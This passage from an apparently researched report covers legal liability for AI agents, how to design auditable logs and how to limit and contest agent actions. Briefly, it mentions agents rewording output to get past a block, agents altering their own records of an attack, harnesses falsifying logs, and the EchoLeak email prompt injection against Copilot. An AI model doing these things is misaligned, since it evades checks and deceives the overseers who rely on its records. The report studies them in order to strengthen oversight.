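The manufacturer may reply that it never kept a trace. The directive requires it to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the court probably can't presume a defect simply because the manufacturer failed to produce a trace that never existed.

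The woman then has three other routes. First, a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, and the recitals say this includes a product that lacks legally required logging. But a photo-sorting agent is not high-risk, so the AI Act doesn't require it to keep logs. Second, she could argue that the agent obviously malfunctioned. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle exploding in normal use, and deleting every photograph when asked to delete duplicates seems almost as clear. Third, she could argue that proving a defect is excessively difficult, and use her request and the state of the storage afterwards to show that one was likely.

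She has a reasonable case because the result is so different from the request. Someone whose agent deleted 40 photographs out of 10,000 would have a much harder case to make. The manufacturer could suggest that the user had deleted them or had told the agent to, and without a trace neither side could easily prove what happened. The user would probably lose, because the burden of proof is initially on the user.

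Keeping no logs can therefore help a manufacturer, but it is also a risk, because once a court has presumed a defect, the manufacturer needs evidence to disprove it. A manufacturer with a full trace could show that the user had selected the folder and confirmed the deletion. The court could then reduce or refuse compensation if she had been at fault. Her approval should count for less if the prompt was vague, since, according to the recitals, people lose concentration and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

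The manufacturer also has a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. National courts will have to decide how far this defence covers an agent's unexpected behaviour, because the recitals also say that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop such behaviour.

Even legally required logs may be gone when someone needs them. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Another company may also hold the relevant log, and the directive leaves evidence from third parties to national law. If the model's provider supplied a defective component, she can also sue the provider and ask for its records.

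The directive does not cover a business merely because it uses an agent badly. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have eased the burden of proof in some fault-based claims, including claims against deployers, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A person harmed by a company's careless use of an agent generally has to rely on national law, or on the GDPR if personal data is involved.

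### Whether a company can blame its AI

Courts and legislators in North America have been unsympathetic to companies that try to pass responsibility to their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Its policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

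Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Nobody had to explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked.

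The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a missing explanation matters least when the person harmed can prove the error without it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and comparing it with the airline's policy made the error plain. A person harmed by an agent working in the background may have no such record.

California adopted a similar principle in AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The statute doesn't require anyone to keep a log, so a plaintiff without one may still be unable to prove what the agent did.

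*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) shows what can happen when the manufacturer holds the evidence. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Florida and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The car sent a record of the crash to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. A specialist they hired found evidence on the car's computer that Tesla had received it, and the data then turned up on the company's servers. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately.

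The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had a physical computer to examine and enough money at stake to justify hiring a specialist. Most agents run on a company's servers, so users have no device to examine, and few would hire a specialist to investigate a deleted folder.

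Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. It applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for that harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A company that routinely deletes traces after 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit, would usually face no penalty under this rule.

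### Mistakes by a person's own agent

The person harmed may also be the agent's own user. Suppose a woman in Ohio tells her shopping agent to buy one printer, and it orders ten from an online shop. The order may bind her, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets people form contracts through software even if nobody reviews the transaction.

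Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel the effect of an error they made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", such as a shop's automated checkout, if that system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying what they received, and not have benefited from it. A company can't remove this protection through its terms and conditions.

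The woman would have trouble using this section because it covers an error "made by the individual". She asked for one printer, and her own software made the mistake. She could argue that the law treats her agent's actions as hers, so its errors should be hers too. But the official comments on UETA describe such software as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. That reasoning makes her responsible for the order without clearly allowing her to undo it.

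The shop's checkout probably also showed a page with the quantity and a button to change it. That page gave the buyer a chance to correct the order, even though only her agent saw it. UETA's drafters had in mind a person who types 10 instead of 1. A confirmation page is a sensible protection for that person, but it does much less for someone whose agent clicks through it.

She might still rely on the general law of mistake, especially if the shop had reason to know that the order was wrong. Using the shop's returns policy may be easier. In the EU, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so a buyer there could return the printers without proving whose mistake it was. That right does not cover flights or hotel bookings for specific dates, which people also ask agents to buy.

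### Official frameworks in Singapore and Australia

According to Huang, Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI recommends that organisations assess risks in advance, limit an agent's permissions, make people accountable, test the agent and monitor it continuously. He objects that the framework still relies mainly on identifying risky actions in advance, so it may miss a series of permitted steps that leads to a result nobody authorised. A customer can't sue a company merely for ignoring the framework, but a court might consider it when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

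An Australian parliamentary committee on AI presented its final report on 24 November 2026. According to Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the committee recommended that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible. Neely concludes that businesses need good records because they, never the agent, will have to answer in a dispute. The recommendation is not yet law, and his summary of it mentions no specific duty to keep logs.

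The United States and its allies have also issued guidance. The Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, reviewed the White House's AI policy framework of March 2026 and the cybersecurity guidance that six national agencies published that May. According to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, the council found that neither fully resolved who is accountable for AI agents.

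### What users still cannot obtain

A person who uses an ordinary agent has no general right to its complete trace. In the EU, the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their own personal data, which may include their instructions and parts of the agent's output. This right doesn't clearly cover the agent's permissions at the time, tool calls that involved no personal data, or the exact text the model was working from, though investigators often need these records. A court can order a company to hand over more, but only if the user has started a case and the material still exists.

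Small financial losses are especially hard to recover. A user whose agent pays €800 to the wrong account can't claim under the new product liability rules, and a lawyer could easily cost more than the loss. The user may have a contract claim against the company that supplied the agent, but would normally have to prove that the agent departed from its instructions. If the company kept no record of what the agent did, the user's best evidence may be a saved copy of the instruction and a bank statement.

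Users also have little power to make a company correct its agent. Most of these laws give them information or money after the harm. A data protection authority can order a company to change how it handles personal data, and safety regulators can order a recall, but an individual can only complain. Moffatt won compensation from Air Canada but had no way to make it fix the chatbot.

A judge can order a company to disclose its records and can decide who pays if those records are inconclusive, but cannot make the company produce a faithful explanation it doesn't have. The user may therefore win the case without learning why the agent acted.

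## What must be recorded for an agent's actions to be auditable?

A court can order a company to hand over its records of an agent's actions, but only those it kept, so someone has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong. Nian and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal, which starts from the verdict an auditor has to reach and works back to the evidence it requires. Their framework is a good guide to what a log should contain. Ensuring that people can believe the log is harder, and depends largely on who writes it.

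### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write an audit verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, and ν is the compliance verdict, either "comply" or "violate", under a stated policy. The symbol r stands for the responsible component or the whole responsibility chain, and σ stands for whatever protects the record from undetected changes. In the email case, s is sending the email, c includes any earlier attempts to send it, and r runs from the mail tool back through the agent to the employee.

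Each part of the verdict has a matching condition, and each condition has two measures.

| Condition | What the record must do | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Include the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them | Share of relevant actions with an entry; share of required fields that survive |
| Lifecycle coverage | Show each phase of the run, including refusals, retries and approvals | Share of phases observed; number of steps (or length of time) in the missing phases |
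| Policy checkability | Contain the facts that each rule depends on | Share of rules an auditor can decide; delay before a violation becomes detectable |
| Responsibility attribution | Connect each action to the people and components behind it | Share of actions with a full responsibility chain; average length of the recorded chain |
| Evidence integrity | Reveal any later changes to the record | Level of protection; time needed to verify it |

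A log can meet one condition for auditability and fail another. Suppose a company's rules block an agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and an employee approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, the run appears to have gone smoothly. An auditor who knew about the block might ask whether the agent had fixed the problem or just found wording that got past the check.

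Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor needs all five conditions, because the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy if any one is missing. They have no formal proof that the list is complete, and they acknowledge that future agents, such as robots, may need more conditions.

### Scoring the email agent's log

Suppose a version of the email run has ten relevant actions. The agent makes four database queries and two calls to an outside service, saves a draft, and tries to send it, but the harness blocks the attempt. The agent changes the draft, an employee approves it, and the agent sends it.

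To reconstruct an agent's action, an auditor needs five fields: the tool, its inputs, its result, the time and the account used. The log has an entry for every action except the blocked attempt, but its designers left the result out of every entry. The entry for the sent email also has a field for the employee's approval.

The first two scores are:

- Action coverage = relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions = 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9
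- Record fidelity = the average share of required fields in the recorded entries = 36 ÷ 45 = 0.8

The company also has four rules about sending email.

| Rule | Field the auditor needs | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee must approve the email before the agent sends it | Approval | Yes |
| The recipient must be on the company's contact list | Inputs | Yes |
| The agent may send email only during office hours | Time | Yes |
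| The agent may not send an email after a query has returned more than one customer's record | Result | No |

The auditor can decide three of the four rules, a score of 0.75, but cannot decide the fourth, which is the one that matters after the leak. Record fidelity does not reveal this, because a missing result lowers the average by as much as a missing time.

The run has four phases: data lookup, drafting, the blocked attempt and the successful attempt. The log covers three of them, so lifecycle coverage is also 0.75, with a gap of one step. Nian and colleagues measure the gap separately because a missing phase could also contain a thousand steps.

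Attribution is worse. A full responsibility chain has three links: the tool, the agent and the employee. If the log names the employee only in the entry for the sent email, that is the only one of the ten actions with a full chain. Eight others have two links and the blocked attempt has none, so the average is 1.9.

Under the formal definition, a run is auditable if its scores meet thresholds that the company sets for that deployment. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so nobody can tell from a score of 0.8 whether a log is good enough. Action coverage also can't be calculated from the log alone. If the agent took ten actions but the log lists only nine, evidence of the tenth has to come from another source.

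### Removing the approval field

Suppose a developer now removes the approval field to save space. Action coverage stays at 0.9, and record fidelity stays at 0.8 because an auditor can still reconstruct what the email did. But the auditor can no longer tell from the record whether the agent followed the approval rule, so the share of decidable rules falls to two out of four, or 0.5.

Nian and colleagues state their result about missing fields as a proposition. Let π be a rule, F_π the set of fields needed to decide it, and S_π the steps whose entries could help. If some field in F_π is missing from the entries for every step in S_π, then

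π(L) = ⊥

where L is the record and ⊥ means "undecidable". The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires every field in F_π, and combining entries, however many there are, cannot supply a field that none of them contains.

A company should therefore write its rules first and then list the fields each rule needs. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that records the input to the tool call, the result of every rule, the policy version, and an identifier that links the request to its record. The policy version matters because the company may change its rules between the email and the complaint.

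The proposition applies to rules that software can check from recorded fields. It does not cover a rule such as "The agent must not reveal anything that could identify another customer", because someone has to interpret the email to check it. A log with the email's full text lets a reviewer make that judgement, but the text alone does not determine the answer.

### Hash chains and signatures

Even a log with every field is poor evidence if someone could have edited it after the complaint. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

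- Level 0, none: people can change entries without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: the storage system accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry carries a code that depends on the entry before it.
- Level 3, signed: the writer also signs entries or batches with a secret key, so outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system.

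The code is a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of text. Changing one character produces a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a simple chain that starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". With three entries, it works like this:

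h₁ = H(GENESIS, entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

H is the hash function. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent queried the customer table | 7c1e |
| 2 | Query returned two customers' records | b402 |
| 3 | Agent sent the email | 2e9a |

Someone who wants to hide the leak changes "two customers' records" to "one customer's record". An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 91d7 instead of b402, so the check fails at entry 2. If the culprit also replaces b402 with 91d7, the check fails at entry 3, because 2e9a depends on b402.

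A culprit who controls the whole log file can recalculate every hash, and the new chain will pass the check. A signature prevents this only if the culprit does not have the key. Another defence is to give the latest hash to someone outside the company. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that keeps its log away from the machine running the agent, notes that only such an outside copy can expose a privileged user's rewrite of the entire table. The outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which the chain's own check cannot detect.

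A company can't protect its past logs by signing them later. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature made today doesn't show whether anyone changed the log yesterday.

### Why an agent should not write its own record

Hashes and signatures protect existing log entries but don't ensure that they are true. An agent that can edit its own log could leave out an action or describe it falsely, and the hashes and signatures would then protect the false record. METR found that OpenAI's agents had altered some of the records of the Hugging Face attack.

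Keeping the model away from the log is not enough, because the harness can also make mistakes. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness alone wrote the record in all of them, including the three that kept an append-only log. The other thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain helps by adding one to the harness of aider, a coding tool, and making the harness write false records. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

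They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected them and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the original reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. The records contained nothing false, and an engineer reading one would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

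Dai and colleagues propose a second writer, software outside the harness that independently logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. Comparing this log with the harness's own record shows what the harness omitted or invented. In a test on one model's runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. The check for invented material raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On another set of 115 altered records, two AI readers without the second log noticed 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37% by majority vote.

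A second account can also be wrong. In a harder experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of messages to the model contained the same false result. The second writer still detected the change because it had separately logged the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. These experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and it is less clear how well the method would work for an agent that spends a day using several companies' websites.

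### Three records of the same email

Emails are recorded a second time because the mail server keeps its own log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses this log in a hypothetical case about a firm that says a person approves every external email. The case extends the five-condition framework, which several of the same researchers worked on, from single actions to claims about many actions.

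The firm's policy for March requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval must name the recipient and the exact file. Three systems keep records: the agent, a separate server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that delivers the emails.

| What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All three agree on the recipient and file, and the server shows prior approval | The email complied |
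| The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | The email broke the policy |
| The agent's log names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| The agent's signed log has three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth email, since a person may have sent it |

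The "confirm" click doesn't count as approval because the agent's own interface recorded it, and the policy requires an approval from the separate server. Even a valid approval doesn't show what the person understood.

One proven violation disproves the firm's claim that its agent sent only approved emails in March, but confirming the claim requires evidence about every relevant email sent that month. Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log alone can never provide this evidence. The log could be the same whether the agent sent only approved emails or also sent an unapproved one and left it out. Any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't safely confirm the claim. Signing the log doesn't help, because the missing email changes none of its entries.

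The proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and outside the agent's control. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on a real company. But the basic advice is easy to follow where a mail server, bank or database already keeps records. The company mostly needs to give each action an identifier that appears in both logs and compare the logs regularly.

### How good the evidence is

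Nian and colleagues support their framework with results from three tools that members of the group helped develop. They acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

One tool scanned six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. About two-thirds concerned functions that accept input from the model without checking it. These findings measure auditability only indirectly, because a project with a serious security flaw could still keep a detailed log. Insecure software is plausibly unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but the findings don't show how many of these projects record approvals. The count may also be inflated, since a later version of the scanner classed 615 of its 680 findings in OpenClaw as likely false positives.

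The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call, checks it against the company's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than about 23 milliseconds. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. This is good evidence that speed is not a reason to avoid checking and signing, though the figures don't include the time a person needs to approve an action, or the cost of storing and reviewing the records. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

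The third tool is designed to identify which agent wrote what when the logs are missing. It slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words during a run, leaving a statistical pattern that an auditor with the key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, its score for identifying agents fell to 21% to 24%, while other methods scored 4% or less. That may be too low to be useful, since a random guess among four agents would be right 25% of the time, though the scoring may be stricter than counting correct guesses. The developer also has to install the tool before the run, and it can't show whether anyone approved an action.

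Nobody in the group has yet audited a deployed system from start to finish using all five conditions. The work by Dai and colleagues is more independent, since the two papers share no authors. It gives the strongest support for treating the writer of a record as part of the evidence.

### What other proposals would record

Researchers were asking for better records before most companies used agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed activity logs and agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They suggested that both the deployer and tool providers could keep logs, an early version of the second writer idea. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier, because a user account doesn't distinguish between several agents working for the same user. Identifiers would also help with the borrowed employee logins that Strata described.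 But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask what an investigator would need after something has gone wrong. Their list goes beyond actions and approvals:

- the complete input to the model, including system prompts and web pages, along with its written reasoning and output
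- the exact model version, its settings, and a history of changes to the model and harness
- which tools the agent used, how it got access to them, what they returned and what errors occurred
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart

A record of the cart would have shown the missing item in the pizza order. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also recommends tracking the authentication tokens that tools use, so investigators can tell whose permissions applied. A log should identify these tokens without storing them in usable form, or anyone who reads it could impersonate the agent.

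Public information is rarely enough to explain why an agent acted, as the EchoLeak vulnerability shows. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but according to Ezell and colleagues, outsiders still can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the logs, the model's reasoning and details of Microsoft's defences, though the reasoning might not reflect why the model acted.

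Ojewale and colleagues want to record decisions that people make long before a run. Their audit trail records who chose a model, who approved its release, which exceptions they allowed and who can change the system. It covers the life of a model and its deployment, so it won't show every tool call. But it could include the administrator's decision to give the email agent the whole customer table, a decision missing from the run's log.

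### What detailed logs cost

A log that helps one customer find out what happened may expose another customer's private information. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent. People must be able to audit it because its mistakes could be catastrophic, but its records may contain intimate details about patients.

Detailed logs also let managers watch their staff. An entry showing who approved an email, and how long that person took, is useful after a leak but could also be used in a performance review. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues showing that record-keeping for accountability can raise surveillance concerns and provoke resistance. Employees who expect managers to use the log against them may do more of their work outside the system, leaving the log less complete. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum and recording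 every time someone consults the log.

Companies have secrets to protect, such as system prompts, harness designs and confidential business data. When records are split between organisations, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a provider publish a signed pointer to the relevant entry, along with the entry's hash and a few harmless details. An auditor can then confirm that the entry exists and that nobody has changed it, but still needs permission to read it.

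*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents of every entry by default and can reveal one entry without opening the others. An auditor could read the entry for the leaked email without seeing the agent's other correspondence. The system guarantees that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but not that every action was recorded.

The system in *aiAuthZ* can delete private data without breaking its hash chain, because it calculates each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the private content instead of the content itself. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted content and keeps the fingerprint, so the chain still passes its check. The company can still prove that the agent sent an email and that a rule allowed it, but nobody can read the email any more. If the second customer complains after that, the record will be much less useful to her.

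How long logs should be kept depends on the agent. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a fixed initial period and extending it if someone needs to investigate. They would keep logs longer where mistakes could be serious, for example when an agent handles money. In 2025 they reported that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some business customers, it stored nothing by default, so an investigator would have little to examine unless the customer kept its own log.

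Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving people separate views of the same record, linked by one action identifier. An engineer might see the full trace, while the second customer sees only the action that involved her data, the authority behind it, the company responsible and how to seek a correction. Jenkins and colleagues sensibly test such arrangements by whether each person can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

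### Why a perfect log does not contain the model's reasons

Suppose the email agent's log scores 1 on every measure that runs from 0 to 1, and an independent record confirms it. An auditor can establish that the query returned two customers' records, that the harness passed both to the model, and that the model then wrote a draft containing details from both. The auditor cannot tell from the log why the model used the second record instead of ignoring it. Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation".

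Explanations built from traces have the same limit. Vineis and colleagues' system infers from the agent's next action what the agent treated as settled, but it doesn't examine the computation that produced that action.

Recording the model's written reasoning doesn't solve this either. A signature on that text proves that the harness recorded it and that nobody has changed it since, but the text may still misstate why the model acted. Readers can easily miss this difference. When Dai and colleagues asked AI readers to label their own evidence, they overstated the share that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

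A good log can still let researchers investigate later why the agent acted. If the company has kept the exact input, the model version and the settings, researchers can rerun the model with changes to the input, or examine its activations with the provider's help. With only a list of actions, researchers will have to guess what was in the model's input when it wrote the email.

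## How can people limit, stop, undo and contest what an agent does?

A log that fully reconstructs the leaked email helps the second customer only if someone acts on it. The company needs ways to limit the agent beforehand, stop it during a task and repair the damage afterwards, and the customer needs a way to complain. Developers and researchers have published much more about what agents can do than about any of these controls.

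### What the public documents describe

Shi and DiFranzo measured this gap in August 2026 by examining 46 research papers and 17 other public documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They judged how clearly each described the following functions.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 16 |
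| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Contestation | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one of the sources.

The "partial" column is the most informative because it shows how many sources mention human review or rollback without explaining when the review happens or which effects someone can reverse. When coding the sources, Shi and DiFranzo did not count retrying a failed step as recovery, and they did not automatically count calling the same model again as an independent check. The only clear description of how people can contest what an AI does came from research on designing AI in general, not from a description of an agent.

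Part of the gap may come from controls that companies don't publish and from the way Shi and DiFranzo chose their sources. They included only sources that described at least one mechanism connecting a model to the outside world, so clear descriptions of tool use were likely. Research papers also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the 17 other documents showed the same pattern, with tool use clear in 11 and recovery clear in none.

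### A changed flight booking

Suppose a woman has booked flights to Lisbon for herself and her brother, and asks an agent to "move my flight to Friday". The agent moves both tickets for an extra €120, and her brother misses an appointment on Thursday. Shi and DiFranzo divide an action like this into seven stages, each of which can fail separately.

| Stage | What the booking needs | What can happen without it |
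|---|---|---|
| Permission | Authority to change her ticket only, up to a set price | Her login also lets the agent change her brother's ticket |
| Action | A clear record of which tool call exchanged the tickets | The summary "flight moved to Friday" hides the second ticket |
| Trace | A link between her request, the fare rules and the exchange | The airline sees an exchange but can't connect it to her request |
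| Checkpoint | A pause before the exchange | She sees the €120 charge after the airline has taken it |
| Validation | A comparison with the airline's own records | The agent checks its own summary and repeats the mistake |
| Recovery | A way to restore the old ticket or pay for another | The agent tries again and incurs a second fee |
| Contestation | A reference number and a contact her brother can use | The airline will discuss the booking only with her |

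A strong control at one stage may not make up for a missing one at another. If there were a complete trace but no way to complain, the airline could see exactly what had happened, but her brother would still have no ticket for Thursday. He might get his money back through a good refund procedure, but without a checkpoint he would already have missed the appointment.

Not every action needs all seven. Looking up Friday's flights changes nothing, so nobody needs to approve it.

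### Limits that do not depend on the model

The woman's instruction was only about "my flight", but her login gave the agent access to both tickets. Some researchers want to close this gap by giving agents their own credentials, with narrower permissions than the user has.

Many apps use a standard called OAuth, which lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's flight bookings without their airline password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth fits agents badly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that only two services are involved. An agent may act hours after the person consents and call several services in a row. Developers often get around this by letting the agent reuse the person's own access.

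*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth with three linked digital tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which authorises the agent to act and can state the agent's goal and limits, when the authority expires and how to revoke it. An airline could check all three before accepting a booking change.

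South and colleagues warn against relying on limits written in ordinary language. If a user pastes a credit card number into the prompt and tells the agent to stay under €150, the limit holds only if the model obeys. Storing the card with a booking service that enforces the limit itself is safer. South and colleagues also suggest letting a model translate the user's wishes into formal rules for the user to review. This is convenient, but a user who asks the agent to avoid "financial folders" would have to notice if the translation missed one. They leave testing of these translations to later work.

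Formal rules are also better at describing resources than tasks. It is easy to enforce a rule about which client's record an agent may read, but not a rule that the agent must write a suitable update. Still, the rule about records would have been enough to prevent the email leak.

Agents may also pass work to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose "delegation capability tokens" for this. An agent can add restrictions to a token before passing it on, but can't remove any. If S₀ is the set of actions the user allows, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets allowed to the next two agents, then:

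S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂

Each set of permissions contains the next. The woman's agent might have permission to exchange one ticket, and could give a second agent a token that only lets it look up fares. If someone tricked the second agent, it still couldn't change the booking.

This guarantee is useful only if S₀, the initial set of permissions, is appropriate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose those permissions, while cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding them. If the model includes the brother's ticket at the start, every later token can include it too.

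Huang presents these tokens as a way to govern outcomes, but in Tomašev and colleagues' example, the tokens restrict which folder an agent can open and what it can do there. An agent could stay within those limits and still produce a result nobody wanted. To govern the outcome, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate field in the task request that lists the evidence that must come with the finished work, such as software test results. They offer both ideas as illustrations rather than a finished design.

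*SentinelAgent* (2026) describes a token that carries the user's intention as well as the permitted actions. Each token contains a hash of the one before it, so an auditor can trace the authority back to a person. Software can easily check whether "exchange ticket" is on a list of permitted actions, but deciding whether changing the brother's ticket fits "move my flight to Friday" takes interpretation, which can go wrong.

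A simpler way to catch bad combinations of actions is to keep a record of what the agent has already done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited sequences of actions. Such a rule could stop an agent from sending an email after a query returns two customers' records, even though each step is allowed separately.

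### Signed limits on payments

This idea is most developed in payments. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. According to AP2's website, a checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and a payment mandate covers how much the user will pay and how. Each starts "open", containing the user's limits, and becomes "closed" once it refers to one specific purchase.

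If the user is present, she sees and approves the final purchase. If she is absent, she approves only the limits, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key, according to AP2's description of the process. The records therefore show which decisions the user approved and which the agent made for her.

The woman in Ohio wanted one printer, but her agent ordered ten. Suppose each printer cost $200 and she had signed an open mandate with a budget of $250. The agent's closed mandate for $2,000 would exceed that budget, so a payment company that compared the two mandates should refuse the payment. But if she had signed an open mandate with a general budget of $3,000 for office equipment, the order would fit, and the mandate would help the shop prove that the order was authorised.

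The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that sets login standards. Kaushik, its chief technology officer, expects mandates to help settle disputes by showing what the user authorised and whether the agent stayed within it. Mandates would not show why the agent chose ten printers.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that AP2 cannot check the quality of what the user gets or hold the money until delivery, and that it has no built-in way to reverse a payment. Users would have to settle any resulting disputes outside the protocol. They made this criticism in February 2026, before the current version of AP2.

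AP2 is not yet a finished standard. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 and released version 0.2, which the alliance says added support for purchases made while the user is absent. The alliance is now developing its own specifications, starting from AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard. In July, *AP2*, a guide from the software company Lumar, described adoption as "early pilots".

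Other standards are in development, including a draft framework for card payments by agents from EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies handling a payment see what the consumer had authorised. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win. A signed limit will protect users only where the shop and the payment companies check it, so competing standards could leave some purchases unprotected.

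### Stopping before and during an action

The best place for a checkpoint is just before the first change that is hard to reverse. Shi and DiFranzo would have the booking agent search flights freely and pause before exchanging a ticket. The prompt should show the travellers, the new flight, the final price and the restrictions. "Shall I proceed?" is too vague because the user has to guess what she is approving. The harness should take these details from the airline's records where it can, since the agent's summary may contain the mistake she needs to catch.

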